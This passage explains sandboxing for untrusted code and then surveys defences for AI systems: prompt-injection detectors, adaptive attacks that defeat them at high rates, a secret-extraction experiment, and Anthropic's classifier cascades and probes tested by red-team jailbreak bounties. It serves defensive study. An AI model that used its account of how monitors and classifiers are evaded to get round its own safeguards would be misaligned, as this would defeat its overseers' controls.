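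This works because a process by itself can only calculate and use its own memory. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to make a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. These requests are called system calls. Linux has a few hundred kinds, and a facility called seccomp lets a process permanently give up most of them. In its original, strictest form, seccomp allows only four: reading from files that are already open, writing to them, returning from an interruption, and exiting. A later version lets programmers write their own list of permitted calls.

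The shop could run a seller's discount rule in a second process, which its main program starts and communicates with over a channel. The second process gives up every system call except the few it needs to use the channel and exit. It then receives the price and the rule, runs the rule, and sends back the answer. The seller may use all of Python, including every form of reflection. If his rule reaches the function for opening files and calls it, the kernel refuses the request or kills the process.

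An allowlist is practical here, although it wasn't inside the language, because the kernel accepts only a fixed set of numbered calls, which its developers publish. New Python features don't add to that set. If the kernel's developers add a call, an existing allowlist blocks it until somebody adds it to the list. A seccomp filter written as a blocklist still allows any call its author left out. For example, Linux now has a facility called io_uring, which lets a program place many requests in shared memory instead of making a separate call for each. A blocklist that forbids the older calls but not io_uring doesn't check those requests.

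Chrome still uses seccomp on Linux to sandbox the processes that handle web pages, which limits what they can do without having to recognize bad code. Chrome's XSS Auditor, which tried to recognize bad scripts, was removed after nine years.

A separate process also solves some of the problems that Stinner couldn't. The main program can stop the process after two seconds, whether it is running Python or C code, and the operating system can cap its memory. If the rule crashes Python, the shop's program keeps running. The process sends back only bytes, whereas according to vm2's documentation, even logging a returned object can run more of the untrusted code. The shop still has to check that the bytes contain a number.

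The price is convenience. The main program has to convert everything it sends into bytes and back, a step called serialization, so it can't simply lend the rule a live customer record. Stinner had tried a version of pysandbox with a separate process and complained about exactly this. vm2's README compares several stronger arrangements by their costs:

| Where the untrusted code runs | What it still shares with the host program | Main cost |
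|---|---|---|
| In the same process, behind proxies (vm2) | Memory, permissions and a web of linked objects | A constant supply of new escapes |
| In its own JavaScript engine (isolated-vm) | The process and its permissions, but no objects by default | Someone has to keep the engine up to date |
| In a separate process with few system calls | The kernel | Slower communication, and serialization |
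| In a container | The kernel | Slower to start, and heavier on memory |
| In a virtual machine | The physical computer and the software that divides it up | The same, usually more so |

### Code that starts with nothing

WebAssembly gives similar protection inside a single process. It is a compact format for compiled programs, which browsers and many servers can run. Programmers compile code from a language such as C or Rust into a module. Each module gets its own block of memory, and the runtime, the software that executes the module, prevents it from reading or writing outside that block.

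A module has no instruction for opening a file or contacting another computer. It can call only its own functions and the ones it imports, which the host program supplies when it starts the module. A discount rule written as a module might import nothing. The host calls it with a price, and the module returns a number. If the rule needs today's date, the host can supply a function that returns the date, and the module can then reach nothing else outside its own memory.

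pysandbox and vm2 started with a powerful language and tried to remove the dangerous parts. A WebAssembly module starts with no access to anything outside its sandbox, and the host grants only the functions it needs. If the host forgets a function that a discount rule needs, the rule fails and its author reports the problem, whereas forgetting to remove a dangerous feature in pysandbox left a security hole.

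WebAssembly doesn't run a seller's Python or JavaScript directly, so a programmer has to compile a whole interpreter into the module, which makes the rule slower. The seller's code may escape any restrictions the interpreter imposes, but it is still inside the module.

### The confused deputy

If a program starts with no powers, its designers must still decide how it should receive and use the ones it needs. In a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy described what went wrong with a compiler on a shared computer run by the company Tymshare.

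The compiler collected statistics about its use in a file in a system directory. Ordinary users weren't allowed to write in that directory, so the operators gave the compiler permission to. The company also kept its billing records there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output by typing its name. One day a user typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it open the file, and the compiler wrote its debugging output over the bills.

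Hardy's compiler worked for both the operators and the user. The operators had given it permission to write in the directory, and it used that permission to carry out a request from the user, who didn't have it. The file's name didn't show whose authority the compiler should use. The deputy in Hardy's title is a program that has powers its client lacks and can be led to use them for the client.

The compiler could have used a blocklist that rejected the billing file's name. Its developers would then have had to list every other sensitive file in the directory and every other way of naming each one, and update the list as the operators added more sensitive files.

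Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to one particular thing that also carries the right to use it in a particular way. Programs can't forge one from a name or a number. The user's session opens the output file with the user's permissions and passes the compiler a capability to write to it, rather than the file's name. The operators give the compiler a separate capability for its statistics file. The compiler then uses the user's capability to write debugging output and its own to write statistics.

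A user who tried to send the debugging output to the billing file would now fail before the compiler ran. He can't open that file for writing, so he has no capability to pass to the compiler. The compiler doesn't have to inspect anything or contain a rule about the billing file.

People who type commands on Linux or a Mac use a simple form of this every day. In `sort names.txt > result.txt`, the shell opens the output file and gives the sorting program an open channel to it, but not the file's name. The input still works the old way, with the program receiving the name `names.txt` and opening that file itself, using whatever permissions it has.

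pysandbox's `compile()` was a confused deputy in this sense. Untrusted code had no right to read files, but `compile()` had that right because it ran as part of the host program, and used it to produce an error message for whoever had called it. SQL injection has a similar structure, with the website's database account lending its permissions to a visitor's text. A parameterized query protects the structure of the command, while a capability limits whose power a command can use. A well-built site needs both, since a perfectly formed query can still ask for somebody else's orders.

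Programmers can apply the idea to every object in a language. In an object-capability system, code can affect the world only through objects to which it holds references. It can get a reference by creating an object, by receiving the reference when it starts, or by receiving it from code that already has it. No global function for opening files is available to all code. The objects still form a graph, but the references between them now match the permissions that somebody meant to grant.

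Standard JavaScript doesn't meet these conditions. Hardened JavaScript tries to meet them from inside the language by freezing the built-in objects that all code shares and giving each piece of untrusted code only the other objects it needs. Untrusted code can still use reflection, but it should reach only objects that can't do harm. One vm2 user in the 2023 discussion moved to Endo, a project built on this approach. Hardened JavaScript is the best counterexample to Stinner's claim that a sandbox directly inside a language cannot be secure, although its developers had to restrict the language from the ground up and can't prevent untrusted code from running forever or using up memory.

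### What still gets out

All these designs depend on the software that enforces them. A process limited to a few system calls can still attack the kernel through those calls, and a container shares one kernel with everything else on the machine. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, fixed two critical flaws that could let a hostile module out. Both were in the compiler that turns modules into machine code, and one affected only ARM64 processors. The compiler didn't always enforce WebAssembly's rules confining a module to its own memory.

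isolated-vm, which vm2's maintainers had recommended as a replacement in 2023, has had a critical escape as well. The separation between its JavaScript engines held. The flaw was in the C++ code that copies data from one engine to the other, because even well-separated programs need a way to communicate.

Such failures are serious, but a developer can usually fix them without taking features away from honest users. There is also less code to audit in a good boundary than in an entire language. A modern kernel has far more code than the 126,000 lines that worried Stinner, so this advantage comes mostly from exposing only a small part of the kernel to untrusted programs.

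Side channels leak information across a boundary without breaking it. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that infer the contents of memory from small differences in processor timing. Such an attack may let code read secrets elsewhere in its own process without holding a reference to them. Proxies and capabilities can't prevent this, because the code uses only objects it is allowed to have. Browser makers made their browsers' clocks less precise and moved different websites into separate processes. These changes made the attacks harder, but processes still share hardware and researchers have continued to find leaks.

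The most ordinary failure is granting too much access. vm2 has an option called `nesting`, which lets sandboxed code create more sandboxes. The untrusted code chooses the inner sandbox's settings, so it can give itself permission to run commands on the host. Sinha (2026), in *vm2*, reported this as CVE-2026-44007 after finding that it worked even when the outer sandbox forbade loading any modules. Version 3.11.1 rejects only that combination of settings, and GitLab's list already includes two ways around the check. Simek regards the option as an escape hatch "by design" and advises against using it with untrusted code.

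Narrower permissions can also give code more power than their names suggest. An operator might reasonably let sandboxed code use Node.js's cryptography module, expecting it only to do calculations. According to GitLab, that permission could let untrusted code load native code into the host process in vm2 3.11.6. The later version of vm2's README tells operators to allow as few modules as they can, and to treat the setting that allows all of them as equivalent to having no sandbox.

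The smallest set of permissions for the discount rule is obvious, since the rule needs only a price and returns a number. A customer's script on an automation service might have to read invoices and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they would let the script send every invoice to a competitor. The service could narrow them, for instance by providing a function that emails only addresses the customer has approved. Some designs for language-model agents take this approach. But somebody has to choose the addresses, and the script becomes less useful with each one they leave out.

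## Classifiers that look for prompt injection

If an operator can't restrict an agent further without making it useless, they can still check the text it reads. The usual tool is a classifier that examines each web page, email or document before the main model receives it, and blocks whatever looks like an injected instruction. The operator can add one without retraining the model or redesigning the application.

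### From examples to a score

To build a detector, engineers collect many text samples and label each as harmless or as an injection. For *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) assembled 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets, because the makers of earlier detectors had not released their training data. They then fine-tuned a small language model, meaning they trained an existing model further on the labelled samples until it scored injections high and harmless text low. Most detectors are built this way, and they are small enough to check every input quickly.

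A classifier can learn any difference between the two sets of samples it is trained on, including ones unrelated to attacks. In an early version of the test in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the injections were single sentences of about 20 words and the harmless samples were documents of about 120 words. A classifier could score almost perfectly by using length alone. The researchers corrected this by placing each injection in the middle of an ordinary document, which is also how injections reach an agent.

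Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, went further. Their team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, gathered more than 32,000 examples of injections that a browser agent had met on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. For each example they made two copies of a web page that differed only in whether the injection was present. Their detector gives a page *x* a score *f(x)*, and training minimizes this quantity for each pair:

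`classification error + λ × softplus(m − f(attacked) + f(clean))`

The first term penalizes wrong answers on either page. Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and grows steadily for positive ones. The second term therefore pushes the attacked copy's score above the clean copy's by at least a margin *m*, and λ sets the weight of this term. Both copies have the same topic, layout and harmless button labels, so the detector can separate them only by the injection.

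The finished detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score of any window, so a short injection counts as much in a long page as in a short one. Engineers then choose the threshold for flagging a page. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5 for Meta's Prompt Guard, whose scores tend to fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines cases where a detector gives a real attack a very low score and the rest of the system treats that score as strong evidence that the text is safe.

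Other detectors examine the main model's internal activity while it processes the text, as the probes of Ye and colleagues did. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that a system could use a score from such a detector to block a prompt before the model writes anything or uses a tool. The study strengthened some of its attacks until they worked on the target models, but without access to the detectors' scores, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would catch attacks designed to evade them. Narisetty and colleagues report that a simple attack adapted to Attention Tracker, a detector based on the model's attention patterns, raised the share of attacks it missed from 69% to 100%.

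### What the detectors catch

Anyone can download Prompt Guard or a similar detector, one made by the security company Protect AI. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders can test it but can't inspect it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the downloadable detectors differ only slightly in size and training data.

The results of these classifiers vary widely between tests. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that Protect AI's detector, at its default threshold, caught 86% of the injections in their main test set, while version 2 of Prompt Guard caught 37%. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard cut the success rate of attacks that contained a stock phrase from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without the phrase, the attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time with no defence and 33.8% with Prompt Guard. This suggests that Prompt Guard was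 working much like a list of forbidden phrases.

Newer detectors score better. F1, a common measure, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 100. BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their paired pages, scored 98.3 on HTML pages. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger general model from OpenAI, scored 91.6 when given written instructions for the same task. BrowseSafe-Guard cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, while the large commercial models cost about $19 to $181.

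The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because its designers trained it on pages from the same collection, while the general models had only the instructions. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, but 7.4% of the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format that many agents use.

Chen and colleagues also ran fifteen general models twice on the same attacked pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to complete. In 74% of the cases where an agent followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as a detector. This is a decent argument for a separate check, since a model working on a task evidently misses attacks it can otherwise recognize. However, GPT-6 Astra, the best detector among the general models, also flagged about one in seven clean pages.

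### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Harmless sentences like "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" are to prompt-injection detectors what O'Brien's apostrophe was to input blocklists. Li and Liu found that Protect AI's detector classified this question as an attack, apparently because of the word "ignore". To measure the problem, they compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests and identified 113 words typical of attacks. They had a language model write 339 harmless sentences that each used one, two or three of these words. The four open detectors they tested, including Prompt Guard and Protect AI's, each classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would get about half right.

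To fix this, they first fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing such words and retrained the detector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the method under a new name in *PIGuard*. In the original tests, the retrained detector averaged more than 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and the 339 difficult sentences, well ahead of the other open detectors.

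Shire and Kim give reason to doubt that this kind of retraining carries over to text from other sources. They collected 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics from public datasets, and wrote another 600 harmless prompts to resemble attacks. The best detector they trained had an F1 of almost 99 on ordinary test data, where it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. But it wrongly flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones they wrote. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on the prompts they wrote, but most of the false positives on the public prompts remained.

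Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. In one training run, the detector gave 32% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1. Only about 5% fell in between, so a small adjustment would have helped little. On the public prompts, Shire and Kim could not get the average false-positive rate below 23% without F1 falling below 95. These prompts are harder than normal traffic, so a typical service would have far fewer false positives, but a company whose staff write about computer security might have many.

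For comparison, Shire and Kim tested a plain list of keywords and regular expressions. It caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. The trained detectors catch far more attacks, but like the list, they sometimes flag harmless text because of the words it contains. Models trained to resist injected text have a similar problem. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting a single token common in attacks increased wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

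### Ten attacks in a million

When injections are rare, even a detector with a much lower false-alarm rate than the 1% assumed for the earlier filter raises more false alarms than real ones. If ten documents in a million contain an injection, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents raises about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones. Checking them all at one minute each would take a person almost 17 hours.

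Few detectors have a false-positive rate close to 0.1%. In its designers' tests at a stricter threshold than normal, BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of clean pages, depending on the format. That would be at least 8,000 false alarms per million clean pages. The problem is hard to see in test results because test sets contain so many attacks. Half the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test are attacks, so nearly 99% of the detector's alarms on HTML pages at its normal threshold are real. If only ten pages in a million were attacks, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

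Nobody knows the true rate of attacks on the web, but the way Chen and colleagues built their collection gives some idea of how much sorting it takes to find them. They started with about 1.09 million different pages that an existing classifier or a set of keyword rules had flagged over a year of real browsing. Three large models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes were for injection. 5.3% of the pages qualified, so an operator who had blocked every flagged page would have blocked about 18 harmless ones for each real injection. Nearly half the pages came from the cruder keyword rules, so these figures don't show the classifier's own error rate.

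### Deleting the suspect passage

A detector that rejects a long document because of one bad sentence also discards everything else in it. Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, which deletes the suspect passage and passes on the rest. It sanitizes text as MySpace sanitized profiles, except that a language model decides what to remove. The model receives the user's request and the untrusted text, and writes a cleaned copy of the text.

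The researchers started with about 19,000 harmless pairs, each containing a request and accompanying data. They inserted a request from one pair into the data of another and trained the model to reproduce the data without the insertion. They also included unaltered data so that the model learned to copy harmless text in full.

The user's request matters because many instructions in documents are legitimate, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. Wang and colleagues tried a version of the filter that wasn't given the request. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent uses tools such as email to complete 97 tasks, but it did so by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. Another early version sometimes removed an injection and then added a made-up ending to the document, which a regular expression wouldn't do. The researchers reduced this problem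 by training the filter on texts that broke off abruptly.

DataFilter disrupted the agent's work much less than the detectors did. Without an attack, the agent completed 81.4% of its AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 79.4% with DataFilter, 71.1% with Prompt Guard and 36.6% with DataSentinel, a research detector. DataSentinel's drop was mainly because of false positives.

DataFilter is a language model that reads hostile text, so an attacker can aim instructions at it as well as at the agent it protects. Wang and colleagues wrote some such attacks by hand, and at most 1% succeeded. They also had DataFilter tested with the stronger automated attacks from the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues.

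### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team tailored automated attacks to each defence, assuming that attackers had plenty of computing power, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

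The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Among the detectors, the automated attacks had success rates above 90% against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. In a selection of cases where the team tried both automated and human attacks, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

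Two of the twelve defences relied on something the attacker wasn't supposed to know. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret code while ignoring the suspect text, and if the model fails to repeat the code, it treats the text as an injection. The attacks bypassed it in every case. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design, and 95% when the attacker did.

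The table shows how DataFilter and two competing defenses performed on AgentDojo. The third column gives results for the most successful of four fixed attacks. PromptArmor uses a large model to find any injected text, then deletes that text.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of the best fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
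| Prompt Guard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

One of the twelve-defence study's authors supplied the adaptive results, possibly from a slightly different setup, so the last column may not be strictly comparable with the others. This doesn't matter much because the contrast is so large. PromptArmor looks about fourteen times safer than Prompt Guard on the fixed attacks, but the two are almost equal under adaptive attack.

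These rates apply to determined, well-equipped attackers. In the automated tests of detectors, the attacker could also see the detector's score, which an operator can keep private. Hiding the score gives limited protection, because anyone can download Prompt Guard or Protect AI's detector and practise on a copy, as attackers could with Chrome's XSS Auditor. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

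Chen and colleagues put a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It blocked 94.5% of pages containing unmodified injections from real websites. But few of those injections worked even without the detector, which reduced their success rate from 4.0% to 1.4%. When an automated attacker could revise each injection over as many as 64 attempts, the detector reduced the success rate from 93.6% to 84.2%.

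The detector also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. For this agent, the detector prevented about three successful attacks per hundred attacked pages and caused about seven tasks to fail per hundred clean pages, and clean pages are far more common. An operator might still accept this trade-off if a single successful attack could empty a customer's bank account, but it looks like a poor one for an agent that only summarizes news articles.

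### Checking output for a known secret

A filter can do much better when its designer knows exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in the hidden instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten prompts per round and adjusting to the replies. The researchers, from the company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, compared nine setups.

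One setup screened incoming prompts with regular expressions and then with a language model classifier. It had leaked nearly everything by round 39, sooner than any other single defence. Four setups that relied on warnings or markers in the prompt lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. The setups that never leaked all included a fixed rule in ordinary program code that withheld any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran these setups six times for 500 rounds each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of that length would come to 30,000.

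This rule is a blocklist, but the operator can complete it because they wrote the secrets and know all of them, whereas nobody can list every way of asking for them. An attacker who persuades the model to reveal the token still has to get the reply past a string comparison, which persuasion can't affect. A long random token almost never appears in a harmless reply, so a rule that looked only for the token should cause very few false positives. The rule in the study also covered the rest of the instructions, and the researchers did not measure how many harmless replies it would block.

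The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers counted leaks with almost the same test that the filter applied, searching replies for the secrets and for stretches of the instructions. If the model had revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the count would still have been zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss such leaks. Swept AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells security testing for AI systems and the paper recommends its products, starting in the abstract.

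Their more useful advice is to keep secrets out of prompts altogether. A separate service can hold the token and carry out the operations that need it, so the model never receives the token. Where a secret has to stay in the prompt, the output rule takes little effort and is worth having. It wouldn't help the recruiter whose model reads a CV with a hidden instruction, because a sentence recommending the wrong candidate contains no fixed string to search for.

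## Classifiers against harmful requests: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak filter has no fixed string to search for either, but it can look for a forbidden subject. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the best-documented filters of this kind, screen conversations with the company's Claude models for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. Someone building a weapon needs accurate answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that extracts only one answer is of limited use.

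### A constitution and invented examples

The constitution is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not write about. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

To turn these rules into training data, engineers have Claude write large numbers of prompts and replies, some that the rules allow and some that they prohibit. The engineers create more examples by translating these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. They then train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier screens the user's prompt, and the output classifier screens Claude's reply as Claude writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through.

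The half of the constitution that describes forbidden content is a blocklist of subjects rather than phrases. When someone finds a new kind of attack, engineers can revise the constitution, generate new training examples from it and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

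Anthropic then improved the system and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Prepared prompts can't adapt to a defence, so the 4.4% was probably optimistic. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that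 another came close, and it paid the four $55,000 in total.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate accounts that keep triggering them. But the participants had seven days and a top prize of $20,000, and a state weapons programme could devote far more time and money to an attack.

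### Reading the request and the reply together

Further testing found attacks that got past both classifiers, because the input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier checked only the reply. The attacker had both, so they could understand a reply that looked harmless by itself. This resembles the parser mismatches in older filters, except that the output classifier lacked the prompt, which it needed to interpret the reply.

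*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier that first assesses the prompt. As the model writes its reply, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before. The team used its existing type of input classifier for this, without any special training. That input classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the new design took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers.

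To compare designs, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models drew up a list of key facts from the answers of a model without safeguards, then graded each of the testers' answers against it. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Anthropic called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

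Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce computation, the team added a first-stage classifier that takes less computing power to run. It screens every exchange but can't refuse any. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds only a little computing time, which the user doesn't notice. This eases the problem of rare attacks described earlier, because the engineers can set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack they know of without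 annoying thousands of people.

The cost of such a cascade is simple to work out:

`total cost = cost of stage 1 + share escalated × cost of stage 2`

In Anthropic's version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. Anthropic also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient. With all these changes, the cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the first exchange classifier.

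The weak point is the first stage, since the second never receives an attack that the first classifies as harmless. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had warned about this. In the red-team tests, however, the cascade did about as well as the exchange classifier alone, with five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries.

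None of those five worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty result therefore depends heavily on who takes part. The same team reports no comparable expert attack on its final system, so its bounty figures may also understate what a skilled group could do.

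### Probes on the model's own activations

The final version replaced the cheap first stage with something cheaper still. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

`p(harmful) = σ(W · activations + b)`

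Here *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model already calculates the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. It needs hundreds of thousands of arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs billions.

Training a probe is harder than running one, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to judge a reply as it appears. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to discuss a weapon, the opening is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would then push the probe towards 50% on a question that should score near zero.

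The team dealt with this by weighting the errors in training. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless count very little, so it can rate the shared opening as safe with almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, because a single alarm can stop the whole reply when the probe is in use. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. Each change helped, and the two together worked best.

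The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from testers whose work they had not used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

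In the finished system, a probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The decision then uses both raw scores, before σ converts them to probabilities:

`final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score`

A probe examines the model's internal activity as it processes the text, much as Chrome's XSS Auditor examined scripts that the browser's parser had already identified. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final answer. That is plausible, but the earlier study on classifiers that use less compute noted that probes might do worse under direct attack, because they are part of the model that the attacker is manipulating. It hadn't tested this. An adapted attack did defeat Attention Tracker, which also relies on a model's internal activity.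 The red-team test of the finished system is better evidence than either argument, since the testers were attacking a live probe.

### What the red-teaming found

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
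|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic estimates that the finished system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

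The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the finished system had been as easy to break as the old one, testers would have found about three of the 14 vulnerabilities in it, given how many queries each system received. Assuming every query was equally likely to find a vulnerability, they would have found one or none by luck about one time in seven. The evidence is firmer that reading both halves of the exchange helps. The three newer designs all do this, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design.

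The tests also differed. The old and new classifiers guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two designs. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

Anthropic also reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the finished system, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But elsewhere in the same paper, it defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. By that definition, the one vulnerability testers found was universal, because it worked on at least six.

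Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But when the team rebuilt the old design for this comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. Both intermediate designs refused less than the finished one.

Still, 0.05% is a very low rate, equal to one flagged query in 2,000. Anthropic measured it in December 2025 on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the false-positive rate is even lower. The injection detector BrowseSafe-Guard raises false alarms far more often. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for the details of making a nerve agent.

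During development, the team found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't block an exchange if a configuration error keeps its output from being used, so the team recommends testing the system end to end.

### What evasion costs the attacker

An SQL injection that gets past a blocklist does as much damage as it would with no filter. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may be less effective than it would be with no filter, because some ways of hiding a conversation from a classifier also make the model's answers worse.

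To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had evaded the old design and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and to 49% under the other. A person following instructions of that quality would make many mistakes and might not know which steps were wrong.

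The gap between the two results is less reassuring. One successful attack reduced the model's performance by 42 percentage points and another by 25, so a third might reduce it very little. The researchers also expect that attackers can find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests that skilled attackers can already get past AI safeguards. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

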